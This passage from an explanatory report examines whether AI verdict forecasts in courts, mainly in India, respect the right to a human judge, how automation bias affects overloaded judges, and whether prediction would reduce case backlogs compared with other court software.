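Someone who receives all this information may still want a person to decide the case. Satterthwaite argues that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal includes a right to a human judge. This is her interpretation of article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which establishes the right to such a tribunal but does not specify that the judge must be human. She also recommends that states never use predictive analytics as a basis for prosecution or detention, which would rule out refusing bail because of a forecast.

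The judges Satterthwaite consulted agreed that AI must never make final decisions. Some said family cases need sensitivity and human understanding, or that respect for a criminal defendant's dignity requires a person to decide guilt. Others said AI cannot reason and so cannot give a reasoned decision. This last argument is now the weakest, since in Posner and Saran's car accident experiment the best LLMs applied the law more consistently than federal judges. The argument from dignity does not depend on how capable AI is. In a 2025 judgment that Satterthwaite quotes, Pakistan's Supreme Court said people see justice as legitimate because they believe another person has "truly listened, understood and acted with conscience".

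Accountability is another reason. A judge who ignores the date on Joshi's letter has signed the judgment and may have to answer for it. Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks whether the judge or the maker of the AI program is responsible for errors in a judgment the program wrote. The Chubut tribunal held the judge who signs fully responsible, but that answer doesn't work if no judge signs.

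One argument against insisting on a human judge is that the right to a fair hearing includes a hearing without unreasonable delay, so a person who waits twelve years for a human judge has lost part of that right. Satterthwaite acknowledges the problem of delay, noting that about a third of the world's prisoners are awaiting trial. She also notes that some countries use or are considering automated decisions, supervised by a judge, for high-volume cases such as airline passengers' complaints. She writes that many people think speeding up decisions with AI is a fair trade-off in Brazil, given the size of its backlog. She would accept such a trade-off only after wide consultation, full information about the tool and consideration of simpler solutions.

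Suppose 1,000 suppliers sue customers over unpaid bills and would wait six years for a judge. A machine decides every claim within a month and gets 50 wrong, but anyone who objects can have a judge hear the case afresh within three months. If only 20 of the 50 people who wrongly lost object, 30 wrong decisions stand. Judges would also have made mistakes, perhaps as many, and both sides would have waited six years for a decision. The machine is probably the better choice for most of these people.

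This argument holds only if the appeal is quick, cheap and open to people without lawyers. If objections waited in a backlog like the one in India's High Courts, the machine's decision would in practice be final for years. The 30 people who did not object would probably include many who could not read the decision or did not know they could challenge it. A court could reduce their number by accepting objections by phone, free of charge, and sending a judge every case in which the customer had not replied.

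Satterthwaite objects to automating small claims, arguing that people who depend heavily on the money "should not be required to forfeit" a human decision. This wording would still allow people to choose an automated decision, but that choice is hardly free if a human decision takes six years. A government that could offer fast automated decisions would also have less reason to pay for more judges.

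The argument is also much stronger for money claims than for crimes. A court can reverse a mistaken order to pay a bill and have the money returned with interest, but it cannot give back time in prison. People who write cheques that bounce can face up to two years in prison, so a human judge should decide Joshi's criminal case, even if she and the supplier agree to let a machine decide how much she owes him.

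## Does a judge with little time still decide independently after seeing a prediction?

A human judge protects Meena Joshi only by reading her file. The system gives her a 94% chance of conviction, and the best evidence against that forecast is a bank letter dated 3 March. Nearly every proposal for outcome prediction in courts, including Justice Bagchi's, keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review the output and remain responsible for the decision. A judge who convicts Joshi without opening the file has formally satisfied that rule. A judge who uses the forecast still decides independently only if he or she would notice the date on the letter and acquit.

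### Automation bias and anchoring

Adams Bhatti's *AI in our Justice System* (2025) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated processes over human judgment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of drug prescribing in which errors rose by 56.9% when the software wrongly advised against a drug. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research from aviation, medicine and the military traced automation bias to limited attention. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are especially likely to skip their own checks when their mental workload is high, as it is in an overloaded court.

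Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. UXmatters' *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which people spun a wheel of fortune and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 45% when the wheel stopped at 65 and 25% when it stopped at 10.

Judges also anchor on numbers they have seen. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* cites a study of 167 American federal magistrate judges. In one of the study's cases, some judges first had to rule on a baseless claim that a badly injured man's lawsuit was worth less than $75,000. They then awarded him about 29% less than the other judges did.

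Shawn Bushway and colleagues found a similar effect in real cases when they studied Maryland's sentencing worksheets, about one in ten of which contained a calculation mistake. For drug and violent crimes, judges' sentences moved part of the way towards the mistaken recommendation. For property crimes they did not, perhaps because judges knew those cases well. If so, predictions may also have less influence in cheque cases, which a district judge sees every day.

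A judge can be right to move towards a forecast. Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, asks whether the term fits AI advice. In the classic anchoring experiment, the number on the wheel had nothing to do with the question about the United Nations. A good forecast contains relevant information, and a judge who ignored it completely would also be making an error. The judge is biased if they move further than that information justifies or stop looking for other information.

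Both effects are likely to be strongest when a judge sees a predicted verdict before the lawyers speak, because the judge has no view of the case to compare it with. A busy judge can also adopt a predicted verdict without doing any more work, whereas a bail score covers only one of the things a judge has to consider. Joshi's lawyer would have to spend part of a short hearing arguing against the prediction.

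### Five minutes for each case

A district judge with 60 matters listed for a five-hour day has five minutes for each. Suppose calling the case, hearing both sides and dictating an order takes three minutes, and checking the forecast against the file takes another eight: two to read the forecast and its explanation, four to find the bank's letter and the supplier's demand and compare their dates with the case record, and two to read Joshi's reply. The table shows how many forecasts the judge could check on lists of different lengths.

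| Matters on the day's list | Minutes for each | Minutes left after the hearings | Forecasts the judge can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 | 225 | All 25 |
| 40 | 7.5 | 180 | 22 (55%) |
| 60 | 5 | 120 | 15 (25%) |
| 80 | 3.75 | 60 | 7 (9%) |
| 100 | 3 | 0 | None |

Hearings take up the judge's time first, so the time left to check forecasts shrinks much faster than the list grows. Lengthening the list from 60 matters to 80 adds a third to it but cuts the share of forecasts the judge can check from a quarter to less than a tenth. A court with a growing backlog is under pressure to lengthen its lists, which weakens the judge's review when the court relies on it most.

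If three of the 60 forecasts were wrong, a judge who checked 15 at random would find fewer than one of them on average. The judge could instead check the 15 least certain forecasts. That would help with close cases but not with Joshi's, because the clerk's mistake made her conviction look nearly certain.

A judge without a forecast would also have only five minutes and might miss the date. The forecast makes things worse for Joshi only if it stops the judge from looking. Forecasts might even help her if near-certain ones in other cases freed a few minutes for hers.

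Real cases also get more than one hearing, and judges work outside court hours. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) surveyed trial judges in Pakistan, who reported deciding 115 cases a month and spending 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments. That is about 37 minutes per decided case, and any checking of a prediction has to fit into that time too.

Longer files are a bigger problem. The IBM account that Ferrari and colleagues quote mentions files of hundreds of pages. At two minutes a page, a 200-page commercial file would take 400 minutes, which is longer than the court day. A judge would probably rely on a summary, and if the software that made the prediction also wrote the summary, the judge would be checking one of its outputs against another.

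### What judges did with risk scores

The best field experiment on this question took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, at hearings where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. Kosuke Imai and colleagues describe it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The Public Safety Assessment, the risk tool that overestimated violence in Cook County, produces scores for missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Staff numbered cases in order of arrival and gave the judge the scores and recommendation only when the number was even. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

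Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). They could calculate the recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge never saw it. The table uses their counts.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
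| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so the effect is probably real but small. The judge still departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of cases. The share of people who had to post cash bail hardly changed.

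The recommendation did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. The judge was also not reliably right when overruling it. Always following it would have been worse than the judge's own decisions, mainly because it recommended cash bail too often. The data are interim and come only from Dane County. *Triage Score* (2026) uses another randomised trial of the same tool, in Utah, which should help show whether Dane County is typical.

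Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score but systematically departed from its recommendations. They also found that the score brought no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in imprisonment. In a 2019 version of the study, they reported that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences, that those with lower scores received shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

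Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this research and concluded that risk scores have had modest effects at most and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They write that judges in Dane County followed the recommendation 70% of the time when they saw it. In the trial's own counts, 70% of decisions matched the recommendation when the judge had not seen it, and somewhat more did when the judge had. The correction doesn't change their conclusion.

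Judges who often overrule a score can clearly resist it, but they don't necessarily make better decisions by doing so. In Virginia, judges' departures from the recommendations led to longer sentences for Black defendants. In the American bail system that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied, the few judges who did better than the algorithm seemed to use information it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The others tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an out-of-state address is a weak predictor of whether someone will misbehave before trial.

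In Catalonia, by contrast, officials reportedly almost always accept the ratings of RisCanvi, software that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates high risk go on to reoffend. The officials see the rating before they confirm or modify it, and they probably don't know the 18% figure, because the system does not display it. The 3.2% is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because nobody has measured how often the officials would have agreed without seeing the rating. In Dane County, the rate of agreement without seeing the prediction was 70%.

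Some of the conflict probably comes from the setting. The American judges heard the defendant, often knew things that were not in the score, and were free to ignore it. Neither the Wisconsin nor the Virginia study varied how much time judges had, so neither can show what happens when the list grows from 25 cases to 80. The tools also gave only a simple score, with no written argument. The field evidence is good evidence that judges don't automatically obey software, but a predicted verdict with a page of legal reasons is a harder test of independence than any of these judges faced.

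### When the advice comes from a language model

No published experiment seems to have shown sitting judges an LLM's predicted verdict before a hearing and measured how they used it. In the closest large trial, Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to different groups. Most of the judges received JudgeGPT, a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches Pakistani statutes and judgments.

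Researchers read the prompts that judges gave JudgeGPT, which does not forecast verdicts. In nearly 60% of the prompts, judges asked for information. In about a fifth, they asked it to carry out a decision they had already made, for example by drafting the text. In another fifth, they handed over more of their own work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little input from them. Judges who had six 90-minute lectures on how to use the tool gave it more limited tasks, such as improving a text, and asked it fewer open-ended legal questions.

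Appeals did not increase in districts with more of these trained judges. This is a weak test of independence, because many people who lose cannot afford to appeal, and higher courts may take years to rule on the appeals people did file. It also doesn't show how judges used the answers they got when they asked which decision was right.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured this more directly, using questions from the American law school admission test. When participants saw an AI answer with an LLM's explanation, they accepted 89.2% of the correct answers but corrected only 47.5% of the wrong ones. The AI alone was right 60% of the time. On 1,000 such questions, participants would keep about 535 of its 600 correct answers and fix 190 of its 400 wrong ones. They would get about 725 right, 125 more than the AI alone.

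However, the same habits would make the results worse if the AI were more accurate. If it were right 950 times in 1,000, the participants would keep 847 of its correct answers and fix 24 of its 50 wrong ones. They would then be right 871 times, compared with 950 if they had accepted every answer. In practice, people would probably defer more to a system that was usually right, and would then miss more of its mistakes. Judges using a very accurate system may therefore either make the results worse or hardly review them.

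A judge with little time should check what the system cannot detect. In the car accident experiment in *Silicon Formalism*, the LLMs followed the law far more often than the judges did, so a judge who overrules a strong LLM on a clear point of law may well be wrong. But a model that sees only the case record cannot detect that a clerk typed 13 March instead of 3 March. A few minutes with the original documents are therefore more useful than the same time spent rereading the system's legal argument.

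Experience of mistakes seems to make people more careful. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across several invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among those who had come across none. The survey cannot show which came first, since students who check more will also find more inventions. But if experience does teach people to check, judges who use verdict forecasts will learn to do so slowly, because a wrong forecast is rarely as easy to spot as an invented case.

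*An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, a trial that ran in the summer of 2026, tests the opposite danger, that good advice at the start makes people follow bad advice later. Some participants receive helpful AI advice in two cases and then misleading advice in a third. A judge who has seen 200 correct forecasts before reaching Joshi's case is in much the same position.

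### Who takes the blame

If the judge convicts Joshi and an appeal court finds the right date, the clerk and the software share the blame. If the judge acquits someone against a 94% forecast and the appeal court reverses the decision, the judge takes the blame alone, and the file shows that the software predicted the opposite. A cautious judge would therefore follow the forecast in a doubtful case, even if both mistakes were equally likely.

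The difference is larger in bail decisions. If a judge releases someone the software rated dangerous and that person commits a crime, newspapers can report both the rating and the crime, whereas a needless refusal of bail never comes to light this way.

Institutions can add to this pressure, as FaXin's alerts to supervisors do in China. In India, the High Courts strongly influence district judges' postings and promotions, so a judge might worry about a long record of disagreeing with the predictions even without a rule against it. The judge in Dane County faced no such rule, which is another reason not to expect the same independence elsewhere.

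Experts in one study corrected harsh mistakes less accurately when they thought AI had made them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong mark. When the mark was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks ended up 22% further from the right one if the original was labelled as AI-generated instead of human. The label made no clear difference when the mark was too lenient. The experts were not judges, but if judges behave the same way, the harm will fall on defendants.

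Courts also have little reason to find out whether their judges are really checking the predictions. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants saw decisions by an algorithm as less fair than decisions by a human. Having a human review the algorithm's recommendation closed the gap, even when the review was minimal, although only partly for some groups. A court could therefore gain public trust by having judges sign off on predictions, even if their review protects nobody.

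### Remedies and what they cost

The most popular remedy is to show the prediction only after the judge has recorded a provisional view. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who judged three criminal cases from witness statements and received advice from what they thought was an AI. In the third case, the advice contradicted the evidence, and 66.2% of those who gave their own judgment first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the advice first.

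The benefit mostly disappeared once the people who had judged first were shown the advice and could change their answer. Of these, 43.2% were then right, compared with 34.2% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Few people in either group adopted the wrong answer completely. Many chose a "medium" probability of guilt, an option that a judge who has to convict or acquit does not have.

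Showing the advice late can also make people less likely to benefit from it when it is correct. In the two cases where the AI was correct, 63.2% of those who saw its advice first got both right, against 35.1% of those who judged first. The study was small and its participants were lay people, but it suggests that recording a view before seeing the advice is not enough. The court should also keep that first view in the file and require a reason for changing it.

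Some judges already decide a case before they use AI. According to Minnesota Lawyer (2026), Judge Rodriguez of the federal court in western Texas sometimes uses AI to draft a ruling, but only after deciding the case. Deciding first is much easier for a judge who has time to prepare than for one with 60 matters to handle before the end of the day.

An overloaded court could ask less of the judge. Before the forecast appears in a cheque case, the judge could type in two dates from the original documents, the day the bank gave notice and the day the supplier sent the demand. The software would compare them with the case record. This would take perhaps 30 seconds and would have exposed the mistake in Joshi's record. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that screen design shapes how judges use an LLM's text. Here, the screen would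 direct the judge to the documents instead of to a "confirm" button.

Deciding a random tenth of cases without forecasts would protect the training data, and it is also the best way to measure how much forecasts influence judges. The Dane County trial in Wisconsin showed that a court can select the cases using only their case numbers. If judges convict in 80% of the cases without forecasts and 88% of the cases with them, the forecasts are probably changing about eight verdicts in a hundred. A court that withheld forecasts in a tenth of 9,500 cases would get a slightly more precise estimate than the Dane County trial did. The comparison would not show which verdicts were right, so senior judges would have to reread some of the files without seeing the forecasts.

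Courts could also require judges to give written reasons. If only judges who disagree with the prediction have to write them, agreeing is quicker, and that could decide many doubtful cases on a long list. Requiring reasons for agreeing as well removes this advantage, but writing for two minutes in each of 60 cases would use all 120 minutes that the judge had left for checking. Asking for reasons in a random fifth of the cases where the judge agrees would take less time. In either case, a judge in a hurry could ask an LLM to write them.

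A court can count how often judges overrule the forecasts, but that rate means little by itself. A rate of 3% might mean that judges accept forecasts blindly, or that the system is right 97% of the time. Suppose a court tests two judges on 200 old files, half of them with a wrong forecast. If one judge overrules ten wrong forecasts and the other overrules five wrong and five right ones, both have a rate of 5%, but only the first can tell good forecasts from bad. Courts could run such tests during training, since planting wrong forecasts in live cases would harm real people.

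These remedies take time from the same five-hour day. With 60 matters, typing in the dates would take 30 minutes and giving reasons in a fifth of the cases would take up to 24 minutes, leaving the judge time for eight full checks instead of 15. To keep all 15, the court would have to cut the list to 46 matters a day, unless the forecasts made the hearings shorter.

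## Would prediction shorten the queue and help people who cannot reach a court now?

Predicting a verdict can save a court time only in cases that are ready for a judge to decide. Pookkatt and colleagues suggest that judges could use prediction to "solve the issue of pendency at scale" (pendency is the usual Indian word for backlog). But most Indian cases with a recorded reason for delay are waiting for a person or a document, which a prediction cannot supply.

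### What the cases are waiting for

India's National Judicial Data Grid records why some pending cases are delayed. The table shows the five most common reasons in the lower courts on 25 September 2025, as JurisHour (2025) reported them, with an assessment of what a forecast could do about each.

| Recorded reason | Cases | What a forecast could do |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer not available | 6.2 million | Little, unless it persuades the parties to settle |
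| Accused has absconded | 3.5 million | Nothing |
| Witness missing | 2.7 million | Nothing |
| Court order pausing the case | 2.3 million | Perhaps help a judge choose which orders to review first |
| Documents awaited | 1.4 million | Nothing |

These figures leave out most of the backlog. ThePrint's *‘Tareekh pe tareekh’ is not it* reports that in September 2024 the grid listed a reason for about 19 million of the 45 million cases in the district courts. In Gujarat, it listed one for only 325,000 of 1.72 million cases, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat courts have 17 lakh pending cases* (a lakh is 100,000).

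The reasons for delay also differ between states. In Gujarat, more than half of the cases with a recorded reason involved an absconding accused. In Delhi, absent lawyers held up about 328,000 cases and absconding defendants only 26,000, according to Millennium Post's *Over 15.8 lakh cases pending in trial courts*. A tool that helped one state might therefore do little for the other.

Many cases stop long before anyone argues about the result. Priyamvadha Shivaji, a researcher at the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy in Delhi, told ThePrint that civil cases usually get stuck at the summons, the formal notice of the case. Somebody has to find the defendant and deliver it. Criminal cases tend to get stuck because the accused has not appeared.

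However, Shivaji also said that cases pile up at the argument stage because judges with hundreds of matters on a day's list have no time for long arguments. A forecast could help most at this stage, if it let lawyers skip points that nobody seriously disputes.

Some litigants also delay on purpose. A borrower who expects to lose a debt case can keep the money for longer if his lawyer doesn't turn up. A forecast that he has a 6% chance of winning might persuade him to pay, but it could equally convince him that he can gain only by delaying. His choice depends mostly on whether the court charges him interest and makes him pay for wasted hearings.

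Governance Now's *More judges will not fix courts without better court work practices* (2026) argues that each cause of delay needs its own remedy, and that a court cannot "address absent witnesses through faster judgment writing". It recommends that courts record a standard reason for every adjournment and give each old case a next step, a date and a person responsible. That seems a better first use of a court's data than forecasting verdicts, because most cases have no recorded reason for delay, and without one nobody can choose the right tool.

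### Missing judges and late judgments

India is also short of judges. On 5 February 2026, 4,848 of the 25,894 posts in the district and subordinate courts were vacant, almost one in five. By November, the number was above 7,300, according to *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India* (Mohanty, 2026). The increase probably comes from Maharashtra, which raised its number of posts from 2,442 to 5,471 without appointing judges to match. *A decade of judicial vacancies* (Naik) gives those figures and shows that 20% to 29% of district posts were vacant throughout 2015 to 2025.

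Kerala Kaumudi's *Lack of judges hits Indian courts, 5,155 posts vacant* (2026) compares India's 20 judges per million people with about 150 in the United States. The Indian figure seems to include vacant posts. Counting only sitting judges gives about 15, the number Chandrachud used.

Some judges also take a long time to write a judgment after the last hearing. India seems to publish no national figure for this, but South Africa does. In *South Africa: Late Judgments Surge in Labour Courts*, Damons (2026) reports that judges there had yet to deliver 2,124 judgments in mid-2026, of which 443 were more than six months late or outstanding, against a norm of three months. Of the 443, 184 were from the labour courts, and temporary judges accounted for 93% of those. The labour court has had 13 permanent posts for 15 years. Drafting software might help temporary judges finish, but the pattern suggests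 that the court relies too heavily on people with other jobs to return to.

### A queue of 12,000 cases

Suppose a court receives 1,000 cases a month, decides 950 and has 12,000 pending, so its backlog grows by 50 a month. If a new tool cuts the time judges spend on each case by a tenth, and they use all the time saved to decide more cases, the court decides 950 ÷ 0.9, or about 1,055, a month. The backlog then shrinks by about 55 a month, and clearing it takes about 18 years.

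The table shows how the result changes with the time saved and the number of new cases. The last row uses the February figures for India's district courts, where filling every vacant post would increase the number of judges by 23%. The calculation assumes that the new judges would work as fast as the existing ones and have courtrooms and staff.

| Change | Decisions a month | Backlog, with 1,000 new cases a month | Backlog, with 1,060 new cases a month |
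|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | Grows by 50 | Grows by 110 |
| 5% of judges' time saved | 1,000 | Stays the same | Grows by 60 |
| 10% saved | 1,055 | Shrinks by 55 | Grows by 5 |
| 20% saved | 1,188 | Shrinks by 188 | Shrinks by 128 |
| All vacant posts filled | 1,169 | Shrinks by 169 | Shrinks by 109 |

If easier filing brings in 6% more cases, the tool that saves a tenth of judges' time no longer reduces the backlog. Filling the vacancies would clear it in about six years, or about nine with the extra cases.

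The comparison favours software in some respects. Saving a tenth of every district judge's time would be equivalent to adding about 2,300 judges, and India has failed for a decade to fill the posts it already has. Software could also reach every court within a year or two. Mohanty quotes a retired High Court judge, S. R. Singh, who says that replacing a High Court judge can take nearly three years because the process starts only after the old one retires.

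But a forecast probably would not save a tenth of a judge's time. The Pakistani trial judges in the JudgeGPT study spent 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing. If they worked 40 hours a week, a tool would have to cut that time by about a quarter to save a tenth of their working time. Drafting and research software at least deals with those tasks directly. A judge who receives a forecast still has to write the judgment, and needs extra time to check the forecast properly.

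### More people at the door

The extra 6% of cases is invented, but American evidence suggests it is about the right size. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts. People without lawyers brought about 11% of these cases for years, then 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. If the number of other cases stayed the same, that increase would raise total filings by 7%.

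Shah and Levy found the increase in types of case that need formulaic documents, and none in more complex ones. This is what one would expect if people were using chatbots to write their complaints. A separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, *The New Pro Se* (2026), found nearly the same rise, from 11.33% to 16.94%. ("Pro se" is the American term for people who represent themselves.)

More people reached a court, but there is little sign that more of them won. *The New Pro Se* found that complaints that seemed to be written with AI were more likely to fail than others, and failed earlier. Levy told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that it remains extremely rare for someone without a lawyer to win. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* also reports little evidence so far that this kind of technology helps people.

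Extra cases that fail early at least take less of a judge's time. If each of the 60 additional cases in the example took half as long as an ordinary one, the backlog would still shrink, but clearing it would take 39 years instead of 18. But some of these cases may take more of a judge's time. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* cites a database that recorded 52 rulings about improper use of AI in one month, up from two in the same month a year earlier.

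All this concerns software that drafts documents. Forecasts could instead reduce filings, because someone who learns that their claim has a 3% chance of success may decide not to spend a month writing it. A court that wanted to shorten its queue might therefore gain more from giving honest forecasts to people before they file than from giving them to judges. But these forecasts could also deter people whose claims are new or only look weak.

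### What software has done in Brazil and Argentina

Brazil is the best place to look for results, since its courts have used AI at scale for years. Victor, which its Supreme Federal Court introduced in 2019, mainly sorts appeals, though it is often described as a predictor. Ferrari and colleagues explain that its developers trained it to recognise 28 legal themes that can qualify an appeal for admission to the court. It flags appeals that may involve one of these themes and marks unclear cases "inconclusive", and a member of staff makes the decision. Ferrari and colleagues give no figure for the time it has saved.

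The newer systems mostly draft text. MARIA, which the same court launched in December 2024, drafts summaries and headnotes of opinions for the justices to edit. The Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional questions, has Logos, which helps prepare draft rulings.

The most impressive figures are for that court's earlier system, Athos, which groups appeals that raise the same legal question so that one binding decision can settle them all. By mid-2021, more than 350,000 cases had ended in the lower courts through settlements, withdrawals or decisions not to appeal, without going up to the Superior Court. In cases involving the federal government, the Attorney General's office filed 11.2% fewer appeals of one kind than a year earlier and withdrew more than 1,400.

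These figures come from a 2022 case study at the University of Brasília, and they don't show how many of the cases would have ended without Athos. Much of the effect came from the binding decisions, and the court could have issued at least some of them without software. The comparison with the previous year also falls in the middle of the pandemic. Still, grouping is a plausible way to shorten a queue, because it lets one judge's decision end thousands of cases, whereas a forecast helps with one case at a time. Justice Manmohan has suggested something very similar for India.

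Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ, 2025) counted 83.8 million pending cases in 2023, a year in which courts received 35.3 million new cases and closed 35 million. By 2025 the total had fallen to about 79 million, according to Portulans Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (2025), but nobody has separated the effect of AI from that of other reforms. The institute also warns that civil society has trouble supervising the tools.

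Prosecutors in Buenos Aires developed Prometea, Argentina's best-known system, to draft legal opinions in simple, repetitive cases. Its promoters have publicised very large time savings. Such claims are usually based on drafting times before and after the software arrived, which don't show whether cases ended sooner. There seems to be no controlled trial of Prometea.

Companies make similar claims. Ferrari and colleagues quote IBM as reporting that some systems for courts cut processing time by more than half, but IBM sells these systems.

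### A controlled test in Fortaleza

The strongest evidence comes from a 2025 pilot in Fortaleza, in the Brazilian state of Ceará, of software that makes no predictions. Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes (2026), in *AI and Judicial Productivity*, studied this software, MIDAS, which groups judges' orders with similar wording. After each order, a clerk has to produce a document to carry it out, such as a letter summoning the defendant. If ten orders call for the same letter to ten debtors, a clerk using MIDAS analyses them once, produces the ten letters together and fills in the names and amounts.

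The pilot ran from 30 June to 14 August 2025 with 62 clerks: 25 worked in the usual way, 15 used only MIDAS and 22 did some of each. A script randomly picked which orders went to the clerks without MIDAS, so neither group got easier work. The clerks with MIDAS produced about ten more documents a day, an increase of 37%, and the average time per document fell from about 16 minutes to 12.

The main weakness is that clerks were not randomly assigned to the MIDAS group. Faster clerks could have ended up in it, although the researchers adjusted for differences between individuals. One of the three researchers is a clerk at the court, and the Inter-American Development Bank, which published the study, also helps finance the court's modernisation. The study is therefore not fully independent, but it is much better evidence than a court's press release. The 37% may be too low, because 22 of the clerks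 in the MIDAS group used it for only part of their work.

Pierri and colleagues note that the gain will reduce the backlog only if the bottleneck doesn't move elsewhere. If a case lasts 400 days and spends 20 of them waiting for clerks, removing that wait completely would shorten the case by only 5%. In India, preparing a summons faster would not make it easier to deliver to a defendant who has moved house.

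### Other tools that predict nothing

In the queue example, dictation software that saved a judge the same tenth of their time as a forecast would shorten the queue just as much, and nobody would have to ask whether it had influenced the verdict. To justify its added risk, forecasting therefore has to save more time than such tools, or save time on work they can't speed up.

| Tool | Delay it could reduce | Likely result of a mistake |
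|---|---|---|
| Verdict forecast | Argument and decision | The wrong side may win |
| Grouping similar orders | Clerks' paperwork | A clerk has to redo some work |
| Dictation and transcription | Typing orders and testimony | A wrong word in the record |
| Translation | Preparing files in another language | Testimony changes its meaning |
| Checking filings for defects | Papers sent back for correction | The court rejects a valid filing |
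| Scheduling | Gaps between hearings | An urgent case waits |

A transcript that changes "I did not sign" to "I did sign" could lead to someone's conviction, but a witness or lawyer can spot the error by reading the page. Recognizing that a forecast is wrong takes a judge or lawyer who knows the whole case.

India has less evidence about its own tools than Brazil does. In July 2026 the law ministry told parliament that an AI legal research assistant for judges and Digital Courts 2.1, which offers dictation and translation, were still in pilot testing. IANS's *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (2026) reports no results from either. The current phase of the national court computerisation project sets aside about 536 million rupees for AI and other new technology.

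A useful tool can stall for lack of staff. Pookkatt and colleagues write that SUVAS, the Supreme Court's translation software, produced only 31 translated judgments between March 2020 and December 2021. Human translators had to check its work, and the court found it hard to recruit them. Today's models translate far better, so checking should go faster, but someone who knows both languages still has to do it.

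Scheduling could help with the old cases. The JALDI project at the Vidhi Centre found that courts list repeatedly delayed cases less and less often until the cases drop off the lists. *A Comprehensive Framework for Efficient Court Case Management and Prioritization* (2025) proposes software that would counter this. The software would score each Indian case by age, seriousness, type of law and stated urgency, give the highest-scoring cases the earliest dates, and raise the score of any case that has waited too long.

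The design is sensible, but its developers have tested it only on 10,000 simulated cases. The reported F1 score of 99.7% shows that the model can reproduce priorities in that data, which is much easier than handling real scheduling conflicts, such as a lawyer with three hearings at the same hour. The example schedule also gives each judge 100 cases a day, or about three minutes per case.

Speeding up one step with software cannot fix a bad procedure. Governance Now points out that electronic filing saves no time if several offices still check the same information. It would judge India's court technology by results such as fewer defective filings, faster delivery of summonses and fewer trips to court for the public. A court could measure all of these before and after installing a tool, and they matter more to a litigant than the number of orders a clerk produces.

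### What a free forecast could do for a person without a lawyer

Many people with good claims never reach the queue. In a 2017 American survey, 71% of low-income households had had a civil legal problem in the past year, and people got inadequate help or none for 86% of those problems. Alexander, who cites the survey, thinks a good forecast could replace some of the advice these people can't afford. They could learn whether a claim is worth bringing, and some might not need a lawyer. But they would still have to get through the court's procedures, and people with good cases often lose because of those procedures.

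Forecasts could also lead to more settlements. Only about 12% of Brazilian cases settle, according to Ferrari and colleagues, so there is plenty of room for more. Suppose an injured bus passenger in India claims 100,000 rupees from an insurer, and a trial would cost each side 10,000. The passenger thinks her chance of winning is 70%, so a trial is worth 60,000 to her and she will accept no less. The insurer puts her chance at 40%, so it expects a trial to cost it 50,000 and will pay no more. They can't agree, and the case joins about 860,000 other motor accident claims in the district courts.

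If both sides then believe a forecast of 55%, a trial is worth 45,000 rupees to her and would cost the insurer 65,000. Any payment between those amounts leaves both better off than a trial. Even a forecast that is far from certain can make this work, because it only has to bring the two sides' estimates closer together, which is much easier than showing a judge who should win.

The result changes if only the insurer has the forecast. Suppose the passenger has no lawyer, guesses that her chance of winning is 30%, and will therefore accept anything above 20,000 rupees. The insurer knows that 55% is closer to the truth and would pay up to 65,000, but offers her 25,000. The settlement removes one case from the backlog, but she receives 20,000 rupees less than the minimum she would have accepted had she seen the forecast.

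### Who has the better data

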